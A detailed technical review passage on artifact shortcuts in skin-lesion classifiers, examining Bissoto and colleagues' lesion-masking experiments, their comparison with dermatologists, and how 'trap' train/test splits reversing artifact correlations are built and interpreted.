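Comparing the inferred labels with human ones on the same images, separately for each hospital and diagnosis, would settle the question, but neither Bissoto and colleagues nor Wegley and colleagues report such a comparison. In the conclusion of their 2022 paper, Bissoto and colleagues call their artifact annotations noisy and inferred. However, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) describes ISIC 2019 as annotated for the seven artifacts without mentioning the detectors, so someone who read only that paper could easily assume that people had labeled all 25,331 images.

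The inferred labels can now be checked, for example against the points that Bissoto and colleagues placed by hand on artifacts in 2023. If an image has a hand-placed ruler point but an inferred label of "no ruler", the detector missed a ruler. The points are less useful for finding false alarms, unless the annotators looked for all four artifacts in every image. They are the only later human annotations of patches in ISIC 2019, although they cover only part of the collection. Bissoto and colleagues don't report how often the points and the inferred labels agree, and the abstract of Bissoto's thesis doesn't include this figure either.

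The 2026 masks cover the whole collection, but they are more useful for some artifacts than others. ChimeraNet drew the first version of the ruler masks, so testing a ruler detector against them would partly compare one network with another. The definition of dark corners may differ between the two sets of labels, because Wegley and colleagues counted shadows that the 2020 labelers may have ignored. Ink is the best place to start, since people drew those masks by hand. With 621 inked images, a sensitivity near 0.90 could be estimated to within about 2.4 percentage points, and the nearly 25,000 images without ink would give an even more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

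## How well classifiers do with the lesion hidden

The year before they labeled the artifacts, Bissoto and colleagues looked for shortcuts by hiding the lesion in each image and training a network to tell melanomas from benign lesions using what was left. The network scored well above chance, so it had to be using something other than the lesion's colors and structures. This result prompted them to label the artifacts.

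### Four versions of each image

They made four versions of each image in the ISIC 2018 subset and the Atlas, all 299 × 299 pixels, and trained a separate Inception-v4 on each version:

- In the full image, nothing is hidden.
- In the blacked-out version, every pixel inside the lesion's outline is black. The silhouette still shows the lesion's shape, size and position.
- In the boxed version, a black rectangle covers the lesion and its border. The rectangle still gives away the lesion's rough size and proportions.
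- In the large-box version, the rectangle measures at least 250 × 250 pixels, which is meant to hide the lesion's size as well.

Bissoto and colleagues tested each network on images altered in the same way as its training images. For ISIC, they split the images at random ten times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They also trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, again ten times. The table gives the mean AUCs in percent.

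| Test images | Full image | Lesion blacked out | Lesion boxed | Large box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 subset | 86.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 71.1 |
| Atlas | 83.5 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

On ISIC, the large-box network's lead over chance was 58% of the full-image network's. Most of the drop came from blacking out the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the border is an essential feature because scores fell further when they covered it with a box, but on ISIC that further fall was only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs.

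A random split can put one photograph of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, and a network might then recognize the skin. Bissoto and colleagues mention no precaution against this on ISIC. Such overlap can hardly explain the Atlas results, since those images come from a different collection, and the large-box network did just as well there.

The large box still gave the network information about where the lesion was and whether it was unusually large. The box is a 250 × 250 square, which covers 70% of the image when it fits inside the frame. It is centered on the lesion, so part of it falls outside the frame when the lesion is off-center. If the middle of the lesion is 100 pixels from the left edge, the box covers only 63% of the image. Lesions too big for the square got a bigger box.

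### The comparison with dermatologists

Bissoto and colleagues found it shocking that the large-box network did better than dermatologists, whose AUC they gave as 67%. In their 2019 slides, they put this figure directly below the network's 71% and described both as results on the ISIC Archive. But the figures come from different images and different kinds of answers.

The 67% comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (2019). Brinker, Hekler and colleagues showed 100 images from the archive, 80 of nevi and 20 of melanomas, to 157 dermatologists, 56% of whom were still in training. For each image, the dermatologists chose between a biopsy and reassuring the patient. On average, they chose a biopsy for 74.1% of the melanomas (their sensitivity) and reassurance for 60.0% of the nevi (their specificity).

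Yes/no answers produce many ties, which lowers the AUC. The calculation is the same as for the program that looked only for rulers. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, the correctly ranked pairs make up a share $st$, and the tied pairs count half:

$$\text{AUC} = st + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(1-t) + (1-s)t\right] = \frac{s+t}{2}$$

This gives 67% for the dermatologists. The network instead gave each image a graded score, so it could rank one suspicious lesion above another.

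In *Results of the 2016 International Skin Imaging Collaboration*, Marchetti, Codella and colleagues (2018) scored the same algorithms on yes-or-no answers and on graded scores, using 100 ISIC images. The top-ranked algorithm had an AUC of 72% with yes-or-no answers, set at the dermatologists' average sensitivity, and 79% with graded scores. For the next four algorithms, the gap was 10 to 14 percentage points. If the dermatologists' suspicions followed two bell curves of equal width, one for malignant and one for benign lesions, a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60.0% would correspond to a graded AUC of about 74%, which is higher than the network's 71%.

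Dermatologists' scores can also depend on whether they are asked for a diagnosis or a treatment decision, since a doctor may sensibly order a biopsy for a lesion that is probably benign. Marchetti and colleagues asked eight experienced dermatologists for both, and the average score was 0.71 for the diagnosis and 0.68 for the decision. Brinker and colleagues asked only for the decision.

Dermatologists' scores also depend heavily on the images. Brinker and colleagues' dermatologists scored 0.77 on a separate set of ordinary clinical photographs, although dermoscopy normally improves diagnosis. A systematic review, *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging*, lists a study by Haenssle and colleagues in which 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79 on another 100 dermoscopic images. With only 20 melanomas among 100 images, an AUC near 70% has a standard error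 of about seven percentage points, so a four-point gap would be little evidence of a real difference even if the network had been tested on the same images.

Nobody has reported the large-box network's score on Brinker and colleagues' 100 images. Networks that see the lesion do well on them. *AI outperformed every dermatologist in dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Pham, Luong and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 94.4%.

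The Atlas allows doctors and networks to be compared on the same images, because it records each lesion's score on the 7-point checklist, a method in which doctors add up points for structures they see through the dermatoscope. Bissoto and colleagues calculated that these scores have an AUC of 91.7% on the 872 images, compared with 83.5% for the full-image network and 71.5% for the large-box network. They consider 91.7% inflated because the Atlas probably includes many cases chosen as clear teaching examples. That is a fair objection to using the figure to measure dermatologists in general, but it also means that the 67% is a poor guide to human performance on these particular images.

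### The same boxes on an average background

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same background in every picture, in both training and testing. They replaced everything outside the lesion with a pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images. They kept the four versions, the network and the data splits from 2019.

| Test images, average background | Lesion visible | Lesion blacked out | Lesion boxed | Large box |
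|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 subset | 81.5 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| Atlas | 77.1 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

In the large-box version, the network's only input was a black rectangle on a background that never changed. It still reached 59.8% on ISIC and 64.1% on the Atlas, so the rectangle's position and occasional extra size were enough to beat chance. Its lead over chance was nearly half as large as that of the large-box network in the 2019 experiment on ISIC, and about two thirds as large on the Atlas.

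A black silhouette of the lesion on the average background gave 72.7% on ISIC, slightly more than the 71.1% from the large box with the surrounding skin and artifacts in view. A network can therefore match the result that Bissoto and colleagues found shocking by using only the lesion's shape, size and position.

Doctors use a lesion's shape and size as signs, but size is unreliable in these images. Bissoto and colleagues point out that photographers follow no common rule to keep lesion sizes comparable, so a lesion may look large only because someone zoomed in. A lesion's position in the image has no obvious medical meaning, but it can reflect how a clinic takes its pictures.

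Including the real background around the large box raised the AUC from 59.8% to 71.1% on ISIC and from 64.1% to 71.5% on the Atlas, gains of 11.3 and 7.4 points. These gains can't be attributed to the artifacts alone, because the background also contains skin, lighting and the camera's colors. They may also understate how much useful information the background contains, since some of its clues may duplicate what the network already gets from the box.

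Replacing the background while leaving the lesion visible lowered performance on ISIC by 4.8 points. Most of the information the full-image network needs is therefore inside the lesion's outline, which also contains any hair, bubbles or ruler marks on top of the lesion.

### Which images the networks found similar

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to see what the networks had learned. They used the searches for similar images mentioned earlier, which compare images by the network's internal features. The usual heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, were too coarse or did not work with Inception-v4.

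Lesion size and position mattered much more for the networks trained with boxes than for the network trained on full images, and small lesions no longer appeared beside large ones. The network trained with boxes on real backgrounds also grouped images with hair, and for an image with dark corners, the images it ranked first also had dark corners and a lesion of similar size. With the average background, images with different artifacts mostly appeared in the same row, as expected when the artifacts around the lesion are hidden from the network.

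These groupings fit the AUCs, but they are only illustrations. Bissoto and colleagues chose a few starting images by hand and did not count how often each pattern occurred. A network can also detect hair without using it for the diagnosis, especially if it was first trained on everyday photographs.

### Other masks and smaller crops

In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020), Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues objected that rectangles destroy the lesion's shape, which doctors use. For the HAM10000 images, they made masks that follow the lesion by separating dark pixels from light ones, then cleaning up and enlarging the result. They gave some networks only the mask and others the photograph with the mask over the lesion.

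Trivedi and colleagues' baseline network, trained on the original photographs, classified 82.2% of test images correctly. The eight masked runs scored between 80.06% and 81.7%, and six of them scored exactly 80.88%, even though the masks varied greatly. Trivedi and colleagues took these scores to confirm the 2019 result, but a network that calls every image benign would also get the same score whatever the mask. They report neither AUCs nor the share of benign images in the test set, so readers cannot rule this out.

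The same problem appears in a later study of thirteen cancer datasets, *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 20 × 20 pixel pieces cut from the corners and center of each image. Accuracy reached 93% on some datasets. On the pieces from the 2016 ISIC challenge, VGG16 reached 80.21%. The challenge's test set has 379 images, 19.8% of them melanomas according to Marchetti and colleagues, so labeling every image benign would also score 80.21%. On ISIC 2019, the networks mostly stayed near chance. The center pieces are a poor test because the center of a dermoscopy image usually shows the lesion.

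Neither study adds much to the evidence from 2019, which rests on AUC and is therefore immune to this kind of guessing.

### Can classifiers succeed from artifacts alone?

Later authors often cite the 2019 result for a more specific claim than it supports. *CAMEO* (2026), for example, cites it as pointing to rulers, ink, hair and frame borders as the evidence left when the lesion was gone. Bissoto and colleagues suspected artifacts in 2019, but they had no artifact labels to check against and left the exact causes to future work.

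The large-box network's input also included healthy skin. Bissoto and colleagues thought this skin was unlikely to hold useful medical information, because the standard checklists cover only the lesion. But *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists redness and surrounding pigmentation among the signs that can support a diagnosis. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) reports that removing the whole background made classification significantly worse, and cites earlier work in which the lesion's color relative to the skin around it was an important feature. Relative color cannot explain the 71%, because a large box hides the lesion's color, but redness and pigmentation could still be visible at the edges. The skin may also give some indication of the patient's age, which is related to the risk of melanoma.

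The Atlas results make it even less likely that artifacts explain the whole score. The Atlas has no patches or gel borders and few dark corners, and the ink and ruler detectors did poorly on it when a box covered most of each image. If the large-box network had depended mainly on these artifacts, its AUC should have been lower on the Atlas than on ISIC, but it was 71.5% on the Atlas and 71.1% on ISIC.

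A direct test would be to train a model on only the seven yes/no labels, but nobody seems to have published one. The AUC of about 66% calculated earlier from the weak individual correlations is only a rough estimate, so we still don't know whether a classifier using the seven artifacts together could reach 71%, or even clearly exceed 60%.

The test would be easy to run, since the labels are public and seven yes/no answers allow only 128 combinations. With the 2,594 ISIC images, about a fifth of them melanomas, an AUC near 66% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Researchers could also run the test on images, using the masks that Wegley and colleagues published in 2026 to blank out everything except the pixels marked as dark corners, rulers, ink or hair. This would remove the skin and keep the color and position of those artifacts, but it would also remove patches.

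### When the network can see the lesion

Even a high score from artifacts alone would not show that a classifier trained on full images uses them. A network trained on images with the lesion boxed out can learn only from what remains, but a weak cue at the edge of the image may add little when the lesion is visible.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, point out that Bissoto and colleagues tested each network only on the kind of image it was trained on, and never asked clinicians to read the altered images. In their own study of chest X-rays, Sourget and colleagues avoided the first problem by training networks on full images and then hiding parts of the test images. For all five conditions studied, these networks did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. This is much stronger evidence that a normally trained network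 relies on the surroundings, although some signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart, lie outside the lungs.

When the relevant area is hidden, the rest of the image does not always contain a usable shortcut. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognize from the optic disc at the back of the eye. The networks had an AUC of 0.44 when a box covered the disc in both training and test images, compared with 0.68 for full images.

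Bissoto and colleagues offered a different kind of evidence that neural networks neglect the lesion. They gave a neural network maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and globules. The maps alone gave lower AUCs than images with the lesion blacked out or covered by a box, and adding the maps to the full image did not improve its AUC. They inferred that the neural networks could not use medically meaningful information.

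A less worrying explanation is that a network that sees the full image may already have found these structures by itself, in which case the maps would add nothing. The maps may also be poor. They lack the detail of the Atlas's descriptions, which, for instance, distinguish regular from irregular structures. Bissoto and colleagues noted in 2020 that the best program for outlining the structures in the 2018 challenge reached a Jaccard index of only about 0.3. This could mean that the structures are hard to find or that the human outlines are inconsistent.

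The trap splits test whether a network relies on artifacts while the lesion is fully visible. Ordinary classifiers' performance drops sharply on these splits when the correlations between artifacts and diagnosis reverse.

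## How a trap split is built

A trap split changes which photographs go into training and which into the test, but not the photographs themselves. Suppose most of the melanomas photographed with a ruler go into training, together with most of the benign lesions photographed without one. The test set then consists largely of melanomas without rulers and benign lesions with them. A network that has learned to associate rulers with melanoma will tend to score these benign lesions as more likely to be melanoma than the actual melanomas. In their 2020 slides, Bissoto and colleagues say that a network that ignores artifacts should be unaffected, but this holds only if the split changes nothing else that affects its performance.

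### Earlier benchmarks with a planted clue

Computer vision researchers were building training and test sets with opposite biases before the ISIC trap splits. Bissoto and colleagues credit Alvi and colleagues (2018), Kim and colleagues (2019) and Shetty and colleagues (2019) with earlier versions.

A well-known benchmark of this type is ColorMNIST, which Bissoto and colleagues cite from Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). It consists of handwritten digits that the researchers colored. In training, the color correlates with the digit's value, so a network can learn the color instead of the shape. In the test, the colors follow a different scheme. Waterbirds, by Sagawa and colleagues (2020), takes the same approach with land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds.

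The planted clues in these benchmarks are strong. Bissoto and colleagues surveyed five of them in 2023 and found that the clue matched the label in 80% to 96% of the training images. If the clue and the label each divide the images in half, an 80% match corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, and a 95% match, as in Waterbirds, to 0.9. The strongest correlation in the training part of the ISIC 2019 trap splits is 0.36, which would correspond to only a 68% match.

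The benchmarks also differ in the correlations in their test sets. The same survey lists a 50% match between background and bird type in the Waterbirds test set, so the background is useless there but does not mislead. Bissoto and colleagues simplify this in their 2023 slides by using Waterbirds to illustrate opposite correlations in training and test. A trap split is meant to reverse the training correlation in the test set.

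The builder of a trap split can only sort existing dermoscopy images, because the rulers and dark corners are already in them. In ColorMNIST, by contrast, the builder can give any digit any color.

### What the solver does

A trap split starts with a pool of images, each with a diagnosis and seven yes/no artifact labels. The 2020 splits used the ISIC 2018 subset with its human labels. The 2022 and 2023 splits used 20,602 images from ISIC 2019 with inferred labels. A solver, a program that searches for the best solution to an optimization problem, then proposes which side of the split each image should go on.

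Bissoto and colleagues describe the solver's goal only in words. According to one of their 2023 papers, it maximizes the separation between training and test sets with respect to artifact presence. For example, the goal is to place most malignant images with dark corners in the training set and most such benign images in the test set. They give no formula, do not name the solver and list no constraints, so it is unclear how the artifacts are weighted against each other, or how the solver selects which ones to pair with melanoma in training and which with benign lesions. Their published code on GitHub is the place to look for these details.

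The following objective fits the description, although it is only a reconstruction. For artifact $k$, let $D_k$ be the proportion of melanomas that have it minus the proportion of benign lesions that have it. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the artifact should go with melanoma in training and −1 if it should go with benign lesions. The solver would then maximize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{7} s_k \left(D_k^{\text{train}} - D_k^{\text{test}}\right)$$

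while keeping the number of melanomas and benign lesions on each side fixed. Some constraint of this kind is necessary, because a solver free to ignore the diagnoses could put every melanoma in training, and a test set without melanomas has no AUC.

This version of the problem can be solved by sorting. Each image gets one point for every artifact it contains with $s_k = 1$ and loses one for every artifact it contains with $s_k = -1$. The melanomas with the most points and the benign lesions with the fewest go into the training set, and the rest go into the test set. Artifacts with opposite signs cancel out. If the split is meant to pair rulers with melanoma and hair with benign lesions, a melanoma with both gets zero points, so its artifacts don't favor placing it in either set.

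The seven labels and the diagnosis allow 256 combinations. The solver uses only these combinations, so images with the same one are interchangeable, and it sets only how many images of each combination go to each side of the split.

The ISIC 2019 split has 12,360 training images (60%), 2,060 validation images (10%) and 6,182 test images (30%). Researchers use the validation images to choose training settings and which version of a network to keep. Bissoto and colleagues drew these images at random from the training side, so they have the same bias as the training images, and a network that relies on artifacts scores well on them. An artifact-balanced validation set would avoid this, but Bissoto and colleagues rejected one as unrealistic because nobody can predict a perfectly unbiased distribution at training time.

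In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues made five splits and used the same five in every experiment. In one of their 2023 papers, they averaged five runs, each with its own training, validation and test images. They do not explain how the test images could differ between runs when the solver assigns every image. The solver may have chosen at random among images of the same type.

### An invented example with one artifact

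Suppose a pool of 1,000 images contains 200 melanomas, 80 of them with a ruler, and 800 benign lesions, 220 of them with a ruler. The correlation between rulers and melanoma is 0.11, about as weak as in the real collections. Each half of the pool gets 100 melanomas and 400 benign lesions. The table shows a moderate trap split, followed by the most extreme one this pool allows.

| | Melanomas with a ruler | Benign lesions with a ruler | Correlation | AUC from rulers alone |
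|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 80 of 200 | 220 of 800 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Moderate split, training | 65 of 100 | 60 of 400 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Moderate split, test | 15 of 100 | 160 of 400 | −0.21 | 0.375 |
| Extreme split, training | 80 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extreme split, test | 0 of 100 | 220 of 400 | −0.44 | 0.225 |

In the moderate split, a program that looks only for rulers has an AUC of 0.75 on the training images and 0.375 on the test images. With a random split, it would have an AUC of about 0.56 on both and might go unnoticed.

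The two sides are not independent. In the whole pool, rulers appear with 40% of melanomas and 27.5% of benign lesions, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. In the moderate split, the difference is 50 points in training and −25 points in the test, and the average is again 12.5. In general, if a share $f$ of the melanomas and the same share of the benign lesions go to the training side, then

$$f\,D^{\text{train}} + (1-f)\,D^{\text{test}} = D^{\text{pool}}$$

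The solver can therefore strengthen a correlation in training only by weakening or reversing it in the test. When the test side is smaller, its correlations move further. With 70% of the images on the training side (including validation) and 30% in the test, the difference in the test moves about 2.3 times (7/3) as far as in training.

### The bias level

In 2022 Bissoto and colleagues made the strength of the trap adjustable with a bias level $\beta$ from 0 to 1. With probability $\beta$, an image goes to the side of the split that the solver proposed, and otherwise it goes to a random side. The split is therefore completely random at level 0 and matches the solver's proposal at level 1. Their slides show results for levels 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

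Some images end up where the solver wanted them by chance. Suppose the random assignments keep the 70:30 proportions. At level 0.5, an image that the solver wants in training then gets there with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. An image that it wants in the test gets there with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Averaged over many random draws, the difference between melanomas and benign lesions moves in a straight line from its value in the pool to its value in the full trap:

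$$D(\beta) = (1-\beta)\,D^{\text{pool}} + \beta\,D^{\text{trap}}$$

For the moderate split in the example, level 0.5 would weaken the correlation in both sets, from 0.46 to about 0.28 in training and from −0.21 to −0.05 in test.

Bissoto and colleagues label the axis of their result plots "training bias", but raising the level also changes the test set. If the score falls as the level rises, it could therefore mean that the network learned to rely more on artifacts, that the same reliance causes more errors on the test set, or both. In 2023 they also pointed out that different levels use different images, which adds uncertainty to comparisons. On average, a test set at level 0 shares only 30% of its images with one at level 1. Keeping one test set fixed while varying the training images would separate these effects.

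### The published correlations

The table gives the correlations between each artifact and melanoma in the ISIC 2019 splits, as Bissoto and colleagues published them in 2022.

| Artifact | Level 0, training | Level 0, test | Level 0.5, training | Level 0.5, test | Level 1, training | Level 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.119 | 0.135 | 0.233 | −0.129 | 0.360 | −0.438 |
| Hair | −0.104 | −0.112 | −0.185 | 0.083 | −0.282 | 0.296 |
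| Gel borders | 0.000 | – | 0.083 | −0.156 | 0.178 | −0.350 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Rulers | 0.142 | 0.162 | 0.246 | −0.074 | 0.352 | −0.335 |
| Ink | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.048 | −0.025 | 0.096 | −0.113 |
| Patches | −0.138 | −0.149 | −0.110 | −0.217 | −0.062 | −0.319 |

(A random split would also keep the test correlation for gel borders, left blank here, close to zero.)

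The values at level 0.5 lie close to halfway between those at the other two levels, which agrees with the description of the bias level as a probability. For rulers in training, for example, the halfway point is 0.247 and the published value is 0.246. Going from level 0 to level 1 shifts the correlation for dark corners by 0.24 in training and 0.57 in the test. For all six artifacts whose correlation changes noticeably, the shift in the test is between 1.9 and 2.4 times the shift in training. This is roughly the 2.3 expected if melanomas make up about the same share of the training and test sets, so the solver probably had a constraint that kept the shares similar, although the papers do not mention one.

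On the straight line, the test correlation for dark corners, hair and rulers reaches zero at a level between about 0.24 and 0.33. A test set at level 0.3 is therefore nearly neutral for these three artifacts, and only higher levels clearly lower the performance of a network that uses them.

At level 1, five of the seven correlations have opposite signs in training and test. Those for gel bubbles and patches keep the same sign. The gel bubble correlation hardly changes, as if the solver had not used it, although Bissoto and colleagues write that they used gel bubbles for the separation. Patches are associated with benign lesions in both sets, much more strongly in the test set. A network that takes a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would therefore score higher on the trap test, and no published correction of the score accounts for this.

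In the training images, the best weighted sum of all seven artifacts would have a correlation with melanoma of about 0.26 at level 0 and 0.62 at level 1, by the same rough calculation as for the hand-labeled images. The real values could be quite different, because a solver that selects images by their combination of artifacts makes the artifacts depend on one another.

The first trap splits, from 2020, were more extreme. Bissoto and colleagues list the correlations in these splits in their slides, and the table compares them with those in the hand-labeled images before splitting.

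| Artifact | Before splitting | Trap training | Trap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Hair | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gel borders | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.51 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.47 |
| Rulers | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.67 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Patches | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.16 |

Here only patches keep the same sign. Gel bubbles are reversed, so nothing inherent to them prevents a reversal. The difference may be because the detectors found few gel bubbles in ISIC 2019, so sorting them would have done little to improve the solver's objective.

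Bissoto and colleagues say that trap splits amplify the correlations between artifacts and diagnosis, which is true of dark corners, hair and rulers but not of ink and gel borders. Ink and gel borders were associated with benign lesions in the hand-labeled images, but the solver produced a trap training set in which they were associated with melanoma.

The ruler correlation in the test set is −0.67 in the 2020 splits and −0.335 in the 2022 splits at level 1, so a network that relies on rulers would do worse on the 2020 test. This difference makes scores from the two sets of splits hard to compare, as do the different images and labels.

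### Missing combinations

The solver can reverse the correlation for patches only if the pool contains melanomas with patches to put in training. If it contains none, $a$, the number of images with both a patch and melanoma, is zero in both training and test sets. The numerator of the correlation, $ad - bc$, is then $-bc$, so no split can make the correlation positive.

A few such melanomas would hardly help. Suppose patches appear with 2 of 200 melanomas and 80 of 800 benign lesions, which gives a correlation of −0.13, the same as in the hand-labeled images. The most extreme split into equal halves would put both melanomas with patches in training and all 80 benign lesions with patches in the test. The correlation would then be 0.13 in training and −0.22 in the test, which looks like a successful reversal. But a network could hardly learn a rule about patches from only two training images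 that contain them, so the reversal would not lower its test score.

Bissoto and colleagues do not report how many melanomas in the ISIC 2019 pool have patches. The published correlations suggest that the solver changed the split in the expected direction, since the association between patches and benign lesions became weaker in the training set and stronger in the test set. Either the solver could not change it far enough, or other artifacts had more influence on the split.

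A split can also leave one side without some combinations that exist in the pool. Bissoto and colleagues found just over 90 of the 256 possible combinations of artifacts and diagnosis in the training images. Some of the rest may not exist in the pool, and the solver may have put all the images of others in the test set. A network may do badly on these combinations because it never saw them in training, even if it has not learned to rely on any artifact.

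Some older benchmarks of real photographs have the same problem. Bissoto and colleagues point out that CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has so few blond men that hair color and gender are both almost perfect predictors when researchers set one against the other.

Adding artifacts to the images would supply the missing combinations. In the same 2023 paper, Bissoto and colleagues placed a colored square on the border of every training image from HAM10000 and chose how often each color appeared with melanoma, from 52% to 80%. Every combination of color and diagnosis is available at each of these percentages, as in ColorMNIST. But a colored square is a poor substitute for a ruler and lacks the real connections between artifacts and clinical practice. More realistic artifacts may become available, since Sizikova (2026) works on generating synthetic ones for skin images in *OASIS*.

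The cleanest solution would be to photograph the same lesions with and without each artifact. Bissoto and colleagues considered this but noted that such pairs are not taken in normal practice and would require expensive, laborious cooperation with physicians.

### What else the split separates

Sorting images by artifact can also sort them by hospital. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 100 melanomas and 400 benign lesions. Dark corners appear in 60% of hospital A's images and 10% of hospital B's, regardless of diagnosis, so neither dark corners nor hospital predicts melanoma in the pool. The solver makes the most extreme trap split for dark corners, again into equal halves, and fills the remaining places at random.

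| | Training, melanomas | Training, benign | Test, melanomas | Test, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dark corners | 70 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 100 | 280 of 400 |
| From hospital A | 69 of 100 | 123 of 400 | 31 of 100 | 277 of 400 |

The hospital now correlates with melanoma at 0.32 in training and −0.32 in the test. A program that identified hospital A by its camera's colors, and did not use dark corners, would have an AUC of 0.69 on the training images and 0.31 on the test images. This drop would look like evidence that the program relied on dark corners.

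The real collections may well follow this pattern, because artifacts depend on equipment and habits that vary between hospitals. None of the trap-split papers reports keeping each hospital's share equal on both sides of the split. In their 2022 slides, Bissoto and colleagues recommend that groups of training images differ in only one or a few aspects, and list imaging devices and demographics among the aspects to consider. The descriptions of the solver don't mention imaging devices or demographics.

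One remedy would be to run the solver separately within each hospital and combine the results. Each hospital would then contribute the same share of its melanomas and benign lesions to training, and knowing the hospital would help no more than it does in a random split. Hospitals that always or never use a ruler could not contribute to the reversal for rulers, so the correlations would probably be weaker. Without making new splits, anyone with the lists of training and test images could count how many from HAM10000 and Barcelona are in each.

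The lesions themselves may also differ between the two sets. If doctors tend to place rulers beside lesions that worry them, the trap training set gets melanomas that looked suspicious and benign lesions that looked harmless. The test set gets melanomas that doctors did not measure and benign lesions that worried them. These would be harder to tell apart, so even a network that made no use of rulers would score lower, contrary to the expectation in the 2020 slides that such a network should be unaffected.

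Lesion size raises a similar problem for dark corners, which are harder to avoid around large lesions. Putting melanomas with dark corners in the training set may therefore put large melanomas there too, leaving smaller ones in the test set. For one of their correction methods, Bissoto and colleagues enlarged each lesion in the test images to fill the frame. But they did this after splitting, and they report no constraint that balances lesion size between the training and test sets.

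The mix of benign diagnoses can shift too. Bissoto noted in his 2024 slides that pen marks are more common with actinic keratoses and basal cell carcinomas than with other lesions in the 2019 challenge's training data. The trap splits count actinic keratoses as benign, so putting inked benign lesions in the test set will tend to put more actinic keratoses there. The effect is probably small, since even at level 1 the correlation for ink is only 0.096 in the training set and −0.113 in the test set.

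Repeated photographs of the same patient or lesion can affect the comparison between bias levels. *Deep-Learning Ensembles for Skin-Lesion Segmentation, Analysis, Classification* (2018) describes how a team in the 2018 ISIC challenge accounted for case numbers, aliases and near-duplicates when dividing the images, to limit contamination between the parts. The trap-split papers report no such precaution, and the bias level applies to individual images.

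Suppose a collection contains two nearly identical photographs of one lesion, with the same artifact labels. At level 0, if one is in the test set, the other has a 70% chance of being on the training side, and the network may simply recognize the lesion. At level 1, the solver may put both on the same side because they belong to the same type. The network then loses this advantage, and its score falls for a reason unrelated to artifacts. At level 0.5, the chance that the other photograph is on the training side would be about 53%.

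The opposite can happen when a doctor photographs the same melanoma twice, once with a ruler and once without. A trap split tends to put the photograph with the ruler in the training set and the one without in the test set, which makes the test easier for a network that has memorized the lesion. How much either effect matters depends on how many such pairs the pool contains and how their labels differ, and Bissoto and colleagues don't report either figure.

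## What ordinary classifiers do on trap splits

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained two networks in the ordinary way on five trap splits of the ISIC 2018 subset. Inception-v4 had a mean AUC of 52.6% on the test images, and the smaller ResNet-18 had 44.7%. In the 2019 experiment with random splits of the same images, Inception-v4 had reached 86.3%.

Both networks did very well on the training and validation images, although the paper gives no figures. Some of the validation performance may be memorization. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues used the first of the five splits in *SwordBench* (2026), which compares ways of removing concepts from image models, and found that all of that split's validation images are also in its training set. They took the files from the repository of *Discover and Cure* (2023), so the overlap may have arisen there. The overlap would not affect the test scores.

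The five splits are weaker evidence than five independent splits would be, because Zaigrajew and colleagues found that they share many images and have similar biases. Their counts imply about 154 melanomas among the 772 test images of the first split, which gives an AUC near 50% a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Inception-v4's score is therefore compatible with chance, and ResNet-18's is about two standard errors below chance.

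On the larger ISIC 2019 splits, Bissoto and colleagues reported in 2022 that ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.58 at bias level 1, averaged over ten runs. In their 2023 paper on test-time selection, they reported almost the same AUC for ordinary training, 0.584 over five runs. With 6,182 test images, about a fifth of them melanomas, the standard error would be about 0.01, so these networks did beat chance.

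ResNet-50 scores higher on ISIC 2019, but the test correlation for rulers is only half as strong there as in the 2020 splits, and the training set is several times larger. The higher score is therefore not evidence that ResNet-50 resists artifacts better.

### Between level 0 and level 1

Bissoto and colleagues plotted the scores for six bias levels but printed no numbers for the levels in between. With ordinary training, the AUC falls as the bias level rises and drops below 0.6 at the biased end. In their later study of distribution shifts, they describe the decline as linear on the logit scale, where an AUC of $A$ becomes $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$. This scale stretches the values near 0 and 1. With an invented AUC of 0.90 at level 0, a straight line on this scale down to 0.58 at level 1 would pass through 0.78 at level 0.5. The AUC would then fall by 0.12 in the first half and 0.20 in the second.

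At about level 0.3, the test set is nearly neutral for dark corners, hair and rulers. Up to that level, a network that uses these artifacts mainly loses an advantage and is not yet misled much, so the first part of the decline is not necessarily a failure.

### What an AUC near 0.5 means

A network that assigns random scores has an AUC of 0.5, and so does one that uses lesion features fairly well but relies too much on artifacts whose correlation with the diagnosis is reversed in the test set, so that the two effects cancel.

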